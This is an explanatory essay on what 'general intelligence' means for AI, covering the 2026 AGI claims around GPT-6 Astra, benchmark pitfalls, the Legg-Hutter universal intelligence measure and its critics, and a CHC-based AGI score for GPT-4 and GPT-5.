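# Defining general intelligence in AI: breadth, learning, reframing and new concepts

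## What "general" means when it is said of an AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with general intelligence, usually measured against human ability. Its exact meaning is disputed, and in September 2026 the dispute moved from research papers into business news. On September 3 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived".

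Neither Brockman nor Huang tied the statement to a definition of AGI or to a test that Astra had to pass. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He posted the same day that a well-known test, ARC-AGI-3, was "now saturated", but he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, as Horne noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Huang's post gave the number of Nvidia chips behind Astra and the number coming next, according to Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026). It was his second such declaration of the year. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as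 OpenClaw as evidence, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

OpenAI has defined AGI in different ways. Its charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has written of AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that the charter's wording makes what counts as intelligence depend on wages, regulation and labor markets, and that the other wording doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools. The two definitions could also classify the same system differently. A system that did most office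 work better than the staff but could not pick up an unfamiliar card game might satisfy the charter and still strike most people as less smart than they are.

### Where the term came from

Researchers were trying to build general AI systems before the phrase "artificial general intelligence" existed. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce a difference between them. If the operation could not yet apply, the program made the missing condition a new goal and repeated the process. The same procedure worked on theorems in elementary logic and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The search procedure was general, but for each new problem a person had to specify the objects,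 the permitted operations and the differences to look for.

The famous game-playing programs of later decades lacked that kind of generality. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016, but it could not play checkers. Both were narrow systems, meaning they performed well only on the kind of task their makers had built or trained them for.

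Mark Gubrud used the words "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of what fully automated military production and operations would mean. Few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, Ben Goertzel and some others arrived at the same phrase independently and adopted it as the name for a small movement, to distinguish their work from the narrow systems that then dominated the field. Their ambition was out of fashion. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines risked being thought "a nutcase". Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, dates the coinage to the mid-20th century. The ambition does go back that far, but the phrase appeared about four decades later.

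According to Science News, AGI at first covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed the idea to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable ones among those. Expectations of skill rose at the same time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean a superhuman system.

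"General" describes how many things an AI system can do, which is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) wrote clumsily, but a user could ask them for almost anything.

### The vocabulary of testing

Most evidence about what an AI system can do comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A good example is ARC-AGI, which the French computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule, and the system has to produce the grid that completes the pattern. The system's score is the share of tasks it gets right.

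A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, applies the term to FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, on which Astra scored 98%. A better model could improve on that score by at most two percentage points. A saturated benchmark has still measured something, but it cannot rank the top systems or show how much further their ability extends.

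Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It turns a test of reasoning into a test of memory. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered about a quarter of the FrontierMath questions correctly. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to the test data while developing the model, and Science News suggested that this might explain part of the success. The access made contamination possible but does not prove that it occurred, and outsiders usually can't tell because they rarely see the training data. A related problem can arise even when no test items have leaked. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition built around Chollet's benchmark, found that the reasoning of the leading models at that time was still limited by what their knowledge covered. If so, a model may do well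 on a new test mainly because its training data included a lot of similar material.

Even an uncontaminated test on which models can still improve may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. ARC-AGI is supposed to measure flexible reasoning and the ability to acquire new skills. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, told Science News that it might only measure how well a model recognizes images, because earlier language models could solve similar puzzles with high accuracy once someone described the grids to them in words. If he is right, years of low scores reflected poor image recognition, and o3's sudden improvement on the test was weaker evidence of reasoning than it seemed. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right. Researchers have to vary how the puzzles are presented while keeping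 the reasoning the same, as the comparison with verbal descriptions begins to do.

The last basic term is the harness, the software that surrounds a model whenever it takes a benchmark. The harness decides what the model sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a striking recent example. Astra scored 62.7% in the plain harness offered to every model, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A score therefore reflects the model and harness together, and a comparison between two models is fair only if their harnesses were alike. Reporters missed this at the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's first story compared Astra's result in the richer harness with an older model's result in the plain one.

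### What a row of high scores leaves open

Even if every one of these defects were cured, topping a hundred benchmarks would not show that a system is general. Imagine Deep Blue and AlphaGo in one box, with a switch that sends each game to the right program. The box plays superhuman chess and superhuman Go, but it is no more general than the two programs were separately. Adding another specialist would add another high score. A large enough collection of specialists would match a general system's scores on any fixed list of benchmarks, so only a task outside the list could distinguish them.

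Unlike such a box, a language model is one system with broad training, and it handles requests that its developers never anticipated. Its scores are therefore better evidence of generality than the box's scores. How much better depends on how the developers used the tests. Science News points out that companies use benchmark results to guide the development of their models. The more they do so, the weaker a good score is as evidence of ability on tasks outside the benchmark.

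Someone also framed the tasks. Benchmarks mostly consist of separate problems with known answers, because those are the easiest to mark. Outside a test, people often have to find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution, and when to give up on it. Some of the evidence from early 2025 on this point is now out of date. Science News reported then that the best agents struggled to order a pizza online, but in OpenAI's launch video Astra booked a tennis court while doing other work. The point about framing has held up better, because a person had still told Astra what they wanted.

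ARC-AGI-3 partly meets the objection. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover by experiment both the rules and what counts as winning. Yet ARC Prize describes the test's scope as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and warned at launch that saturation would not prove AGI. Each game's designer had already decided that there was a goal to find and which moves could reach it. Users of the General Problem Solver had to make much the same decisions for it, and to spell out far more. Open research questions have no known answer, but people have usually already framed them. For example, Astra helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, but mathematicians had already decided that those gaps were worth asking about.

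High scores are still some evidence of generality, since a general system should do well on most reasonable tests. For the same reason, a bad failure on an ordinary task counts heavily against a claim of generality, and more than another success counts for it. As Johnson told Information Age, "A high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark." Concluding that the system is general takes a further argument, which depends on what "general" is supposed to mean.

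### Three meanings of "general"

The most common meaning is breadth, in the sense that a general system does many different things. OpenAI's charter relies on this meaning, and so did Brockman when he praised Astra's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued as early as 2023 that AGI had already arrived in this sense, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests, in Musser's article, that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, so the human case does not support a general law. He claims only that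 language models do not separate language from other abilities so cleanly.

Others mean efficient learning, which depends on how much experience a system needs before it can do something new, regardless of what it can already do. ARC Prize defines AGI this way, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. He said it would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do. A system can have breadth without learning efficiently, or learn efficiently without having breadth. A ten-year-old can do relatively few things but learns new ones quickly, while a system that had absorbed nearly everything ever written might learn slowly and still beat the child on most benchmarks because it could already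 do so much.

"General" can also refer to the ability to change how one understands a problem. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and its citizens wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler ignored the map, the distances and the order of the streets, and considered only the number of bridges at each area. A walker who passes through an area uses its bridges in pairs, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the start and end of the walk can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas in Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

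A computer program could have reached Euler's answer without his reasoning, by trying all 5,040 orders in which the seven bridges can be crossed and finding that none works. On a test that marks only the answer, the program and Euler would get the same score. But Euler's way of looking at the question answers it for any town with any number of bridges, while the program has to start again for each town. His approach also grew into graph theory, which chemists now use for molecules and engineers for electrical circuits.

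"Conceptual generality" here means the ability, across domains, to change the terms in which a problem is stated and to form new, reusable concepts, as Euler did. The term is not standard, and researchers have mostly studied its parts under headings such as problem representation, insight and concept formation. Goertzel seems to have something close to it in mind when he says, in Musser's article, that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and still lacks a creative spark, though this is one user's impression of one model. Conceptual generality also overlaps with efficient learning, since a good way to learn an unfamiliar game quickly is to find the right terms for describing it. ARC Prize observed Astra doing something similar when it made up its own compact notation to track the games' mechanisms.

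## Scoring an agent over every possible environment

Breadth is hard to measure because any list of tests leaves out most of what a system might face. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to cover every possible environment. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they defined each part of the sentence mathematically.

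The result is a single number for any agent, from a program that acts at random to the best agent conceivable. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, and critics have shown that the ranking of agents depends on a choice the definition leaves open. Later disputes over whether anything can be general also involve this choice.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to guess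 one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to a better guess and earn more than one that always guesses one head.

This framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. It is useful here because nobody has to explain the goal to the agent. An agent can discover from its rewards whether the task is to guess coin tosses, win at chess or get out of a maze, just as a dog can learn a trick from treats without understanding the request. Specifying an environment is therefore enough to specify a test.

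Which of two agents scores higher in an environment can depend on when scoring stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a stopping point or a rate at which later rewards lose value, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays. Rewards in such an environment must eventually dwindle, so the environment determines how much early success counts. The agent's score there is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

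### The formula

The next step is to combine the scores from infinitely many environments. The environments cannot all have equal weight, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity unless they are all zero. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. The examiner marks 58 as wrong, although nothing in the data rules it out. Legg and Hutter concluded that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for predicting the simpler pattern.

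Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. No program that prints a typical random string of that length is much shorter than the string itself. They considered only environments that a program could describe, so every environment has a Kolmogorov complexity too. The environments can involve chance, as the coin game does, as long as a program can calculate the odds.

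Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over every environment.

A narrow system should do badly on this measure. Deep Blue would score very well at chess, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue would fail in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has led to the most reward after each observation. The learner would be hopeless at chess but still get a higher overall score, because it can exploit small regularities in a great many environments.

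Agents that remember more or look further ahead score higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would in that round. An agent has a reason to climb only if it looks beyond its next reward to the one after.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score all that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

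### A case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while an all-rounder earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
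| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins, although it fails completely in two of three environments, because its one success is in the environment with the most weight. The formula has no separate term for how widely an agent's successes are spread. Deep Blue's low score therefore depends on chess being complicated, and a system that did only one very simple thing could score much higher.

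Adding more environments does not remove the problem. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the rest, "where more interesting things might happen". Under the formula, an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above would almost certainly score higher than one that does reasonably well everywhere, but they doubted that it is more intelligent.

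The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs the program. Suppose that another reference machine reverses the complexities in the example, so that A takes 3 bits and C takes 1. The specialist's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.4375, so the all-rounder now ranks higher even though neither agent has changed its behavior.

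The choice of machine can greatly change the weight that Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator of fixed length is added, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a string whose complexity runs to billions of bits, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Most of the weight belongs to simple environments, where a few bits matter most. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could reorder the agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines themselves were simple.

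### How much the reference machine can matter

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, the best possible agent on one reference machine, can score close to the worst on another.

One of their constructions depends only on AIXI's first move. In the environment it uses, that move leads to zero reward forever, and any other first move leads to full reward forever. The reference machine is chosen to make this environment so simple that it has 99% of the weight. AIXI, still built for the original machine, then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

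Leike and Hutter's other main construction changes AIXI's prior, the beliefs it starts with, and leaves the scoring unchanged. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, a "dogmatic prior" puts a high probability on a world that looks entirely normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already close to zero. While it does so, it can't find out whether departing would really end its rewards. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about half the time.

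The same construction can also inflate an agent's score. Leike and Hutter found that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They therefore called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude them. Requiring short translators between a candidate machine and an agreed standard would still leave the standard to be chosen, and it might not exclude the dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine that makes AIXI obey the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above one in a thousand can run ordinary programs with only 10 extra bits. Markus Müller tried to settle the choice of machine by working out which machines other machines simulate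 most easily, but the calculation has no stable answer.

These proofs show that some reference machines are terrible choices. They leave open how much scores for real agents would differ across a dozen ordinary programming languages, and Legg and Hutter may have been right that the scores would mostly agree. Still, anyone who reports a universal intelligence score has to name the reference machine it is based on.

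*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a partial remedy for AIXI itself, which is to make it explore more. With Thompson sampling, for instance, an agent picks one hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it will eventually test a threat that a dogmatic agent would obey. More exploration improves the agent but doesn't settle how to choose the weights in the measure.

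Some critics object to weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument has a gap here, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, not obviously one for deciding which successes matter most. A doctor should usually prefer the simpler diagnosis that fits the symptoms, but it does not follow that curing simple diseases shows more skill than curing complicated ones.

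### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, no program could calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is over a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a K of less than a million bits, which contradicts how the string was chosen.

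Legg and Hutter accepted this in exchange for a clean definition, and they compared it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, and no finite set of checks can establish that. But if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Much the same happens when developers build a system to do well on a fixed benchmark. Legg and Hutter preferred to keep the ideal and estimate it, for instance by generating environments at random and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Joel Veness later proposed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

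Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that sampling alone would not be enough, so they redesigned the environments. They replaced K with a computable quantity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its longest response time within a set number of rounds. A short program that needs a year to respond no longer counts as simple and cannot delay the test.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also removed environments that can't be used to tell agents apart. An environment that always gives the same reward is very simple, so it has a high weight in the original formula, but every agent gets the same score in it. They kept only environments in which the agent's choices can still affect its reward at every point. They let rewards run from −1 to 1 and required that a random agent average zero, so that a positive score is better than chance. In one of their examples, a robot has three buttons. Always pressing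 the first gives an average reward of 0.5 per round, always pressing the second or the third gives −0.25, and pressing at random gives zero.

The test then adapts to whoever is taking it. It starts with the simplest environments and a very short time limit, around a microsecond for a computer program. If the agent does well, the environments become more complex and the time limit increases. If it does badly, the environments become simpler. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. In principle, the same procedure would work for an ape, a person or a program, without anyone having to guess the subject's ability or speed beforehand.

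Timing the agent created a loophole, because a fast agent could act at random until its average reward happened to be good and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dealt with this by dropping more of the latest rewards from the average the longer the agent stays idle, so the average of an agent that stops after a lucky run drifts back toward zero.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive timing, to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. The test had seven exercises, each on a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns. Good left rewards behind it and Evil left penalties. The players had to work out which was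 which and where to go. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that could easily be chance.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They had also helped the algorithm by trying 400 combinations of settings and using one that suited this kind of environment. The sample was small, but the trial shows that construct validity can fail even when a test comes from a universal definition. Most of what people know, about language, physical objects and one another, did not help them follow an abstract symbol around a network.

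### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

If a group of academics cannot beat a simple algorithm in environments like these, perhaps nothing is general over all tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support this. They show that no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997.

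Suppose a program has studied a thousand emails and must label two new ones, with 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. The correct labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the program answers 00, it gets two, one, one and none right across those four cases, an average of one. If it answers 01, it gets one, two, none and one right. The average is again one, and the same is true of the other two answers. Averaged over all four cases, the program does no better than random guessing, however well it studied the thousand emails.

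The theorem assumes that all four cases are equally likely whatever the first thousand emails looked like, and so that experience carries no information about what comes next. Suppose instead that, given the earlier emails, 00 has a probability of 40% and the other three cases 20% each. The answer 00 then gets 1.2 labels right on average and the answer 11 only 0.8, so a program that picks up on the pattern has an advantage.

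Legg and Hutter made this point in reply to critics who thought the theorem ruled out universal intelligence. The theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not treat all environments as equally likely. General intelligence is still possible under the theorem, but only relative to some assumption about which tasks are likely or important. Weighting by simplicity is one such assumption, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that it is not neutral.

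Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that no notion of AGI is independent of a distribution of tasks. A claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and how much time, memory and computing power the system may use. Majumdar also considers the idea that an AGI could solve any problem, which fails because some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, have no algorithmic solution. If the claim is limited to problems the system could solve, its meaning depends on how one draws that limit.

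Majumdar also proves that a system can qualify as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and lose that status after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution. For example, if a definition requires success on 99% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 99%, any shift toward the tasks it fails disqualifies it. Any pass mark creates borderline cases like this. The danger is limited, because the system's average score would hardly move and a system that had passed comfortably would still pass. The danger is greater if a "small change" means slightly altering every task, such as rewording each question, because a brittle system might then fail nearly all of them.

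### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence, the usual example of general intelligence, is specialized too. They say evolution made people good at the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easier to us than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They infer that people as a species are bad at chess, and that we call Carlsen good only because we compare him with other people. On this view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

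Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They argue that a system with finite resources cannot be strong in every computable environment, because if it divided its energy among infinitely many tasks, each would get practically nothing. They would replace generality as the goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would judge such a system mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks.

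In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim about human intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They accepted that people don't do well in every possible environment, but argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They said the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

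Neither side's main argument settles much. An old home computer with unlimited time and memory could also run any program, so generality in the Turing machine's sense does not distinguish a person from such a computer. The other side argues that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of every finite system, including a superhuman adaptable one, so this is not evidence that people are narrower than an AI would be. Most of those problems are also patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody will ever need to learn.

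The Carlsen example concerns people's skill rather than their breadth. Dividing energy among infinitely many tasks would be hopeless only if each task needed its own share, but one skill can serve many tasks. A child who learns arithmetic can use it in shops, card games and physics lessons. Legg and Hutter's formula also does not require equal performance in every environment, since nearly all of its weight falls on simpler ones.

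The proposal to measure adaptability is more useful than the argument against generality, because an examiner can time how fast a system learns an unfamiliar task. François Chollet's definition of intelligence is also based on efficient learning and has the same advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues fault it chiefly for calling human intelligence general. But their own definition still has the problem that Majumdar describes, because someone has to decide which tasks are important, and that means choosing a distribution of tasks.

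### Adapting with limited resources

An agent can be efficient by learning from little experience or by using little computing power and memory. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing power and memory out of their measure. Their formula gives the same score to a clever algorithm and to a huge table that lists the right action for every situation, as long as both earn the same rewards. Using a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, Leike and Hutter proved that such a table could bring an agent arbitrarily close to the maximum score by listing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period. The table is only theoretical, because no program can compute AIXI's actions in general and no computer could store them all.

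In 1995 Pei Wang, another early researcher on general intelligence, defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has finite memory and processing power, must respond in time, and may meet tasks that its designers did not foresee. Unlike AIXI, it cannot weigh every hypothesis before it acts, so it has to choose a few to consider, act on them, and correct itself later. AIXI would not be the most intelligent agent by this definition, because it never has to work with limited resources.

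Legg and Hutter reject the mention of limited resources in Wang's definition as either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition need not say so. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller.

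Wang defines intelligence by how well a system adapts when it lacks the resources to try everything. The example of the rat is a good reason not to rank systems by efficiency alone, but this definition doesn't rank them that way. The limit on resources matters because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain, if we ignore how much computation a system uses, trying every possibility becomes an acceptable method, and building an intelligent system looks much easier than it is. A test based on Wang's definition would fix the time and memory available and then measure what each system could learn to do.

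Computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he describes AGI as an artificial scientist. Like Leike and Hutter, he objects that the length of a description depends on the machine that interprets it, so he rejects the shortest hypothesis as a guide to learning. He instead recommends the weakest hypothesis, the one that fits the evidence while ruling out the least. If a robot has lifted a cup safely with two different strengths of grip, it could conclude that only those two are safe, or that anything between them is safe as well. The second conclusion permits more, so it is the one Bennett recommends. In 2023 he proved that, within his framework, no other rule of this kind does at least as well on every task and better on some. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, so it too depends on a choice of task distribution.

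## Comparing a system with the range of human abilities

A claim of general intelligence always depends on a choice of tasks, and the most common choice is the tasks people can do. Most researchers accept people as an example of general intelligence. Some assess AI systems on the mental abilities that psychologists test, and others by the share of people a system outperforms. OpenAI's charter uses people's paid work as the standard.

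Comparing a system with people also requires deciding which people to use, whether they may use tools, and how to combine the results. The same ten scores for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, give an overall score of 57% or 0%, depending on how they are combined.

### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the adult's breadth and skill. To make the definition measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that grew out of a century of testing. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this theory.

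Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll developed CHC theory from correlations among test scores. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a general knowledge test, while the link between vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind is weaker. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses such patterns to group tests that seem to draw on the same ability. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits. The middle layer groups related narrow abilities into broad ones, such as working memory. The top layer is the g factor, which accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests.

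Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points. Narrower tests within each ability are worth 1 to 6 points. The total is the system's "AGI score", and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing science, history and everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
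| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing pictures, folding a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
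| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, in which GPT-4 had scored nothing. Mathematics and reasoning added another 13 points. Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage. Those tests require a system to use what it learned in earlier sessions, for example by summarizing the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before, but both models started each session afresh. Both also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a quiz that models take without internet access.

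Because each ability has a maximum score, the total does not measure ability beyond the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's later success on FrontierMath would add nothing to its total. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure whether a system has the full range of human abilities, and more skill where it is already strong does not fill a gap elsewhere.

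Astra's total is unknown. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the well-known figure of 57% describes a model about a year older than Astra. In October 2025 Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could deal with most of the weaknesses, but lasting memory would need a breakthrough.

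The totals are approximate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions, partly because a model can master a dataset without mastering the ability behind it. People grade the results by hand, and different graders may reach different totals. A zero in the table means that the graders found no appreciable ability, which doesn't prove there was none.

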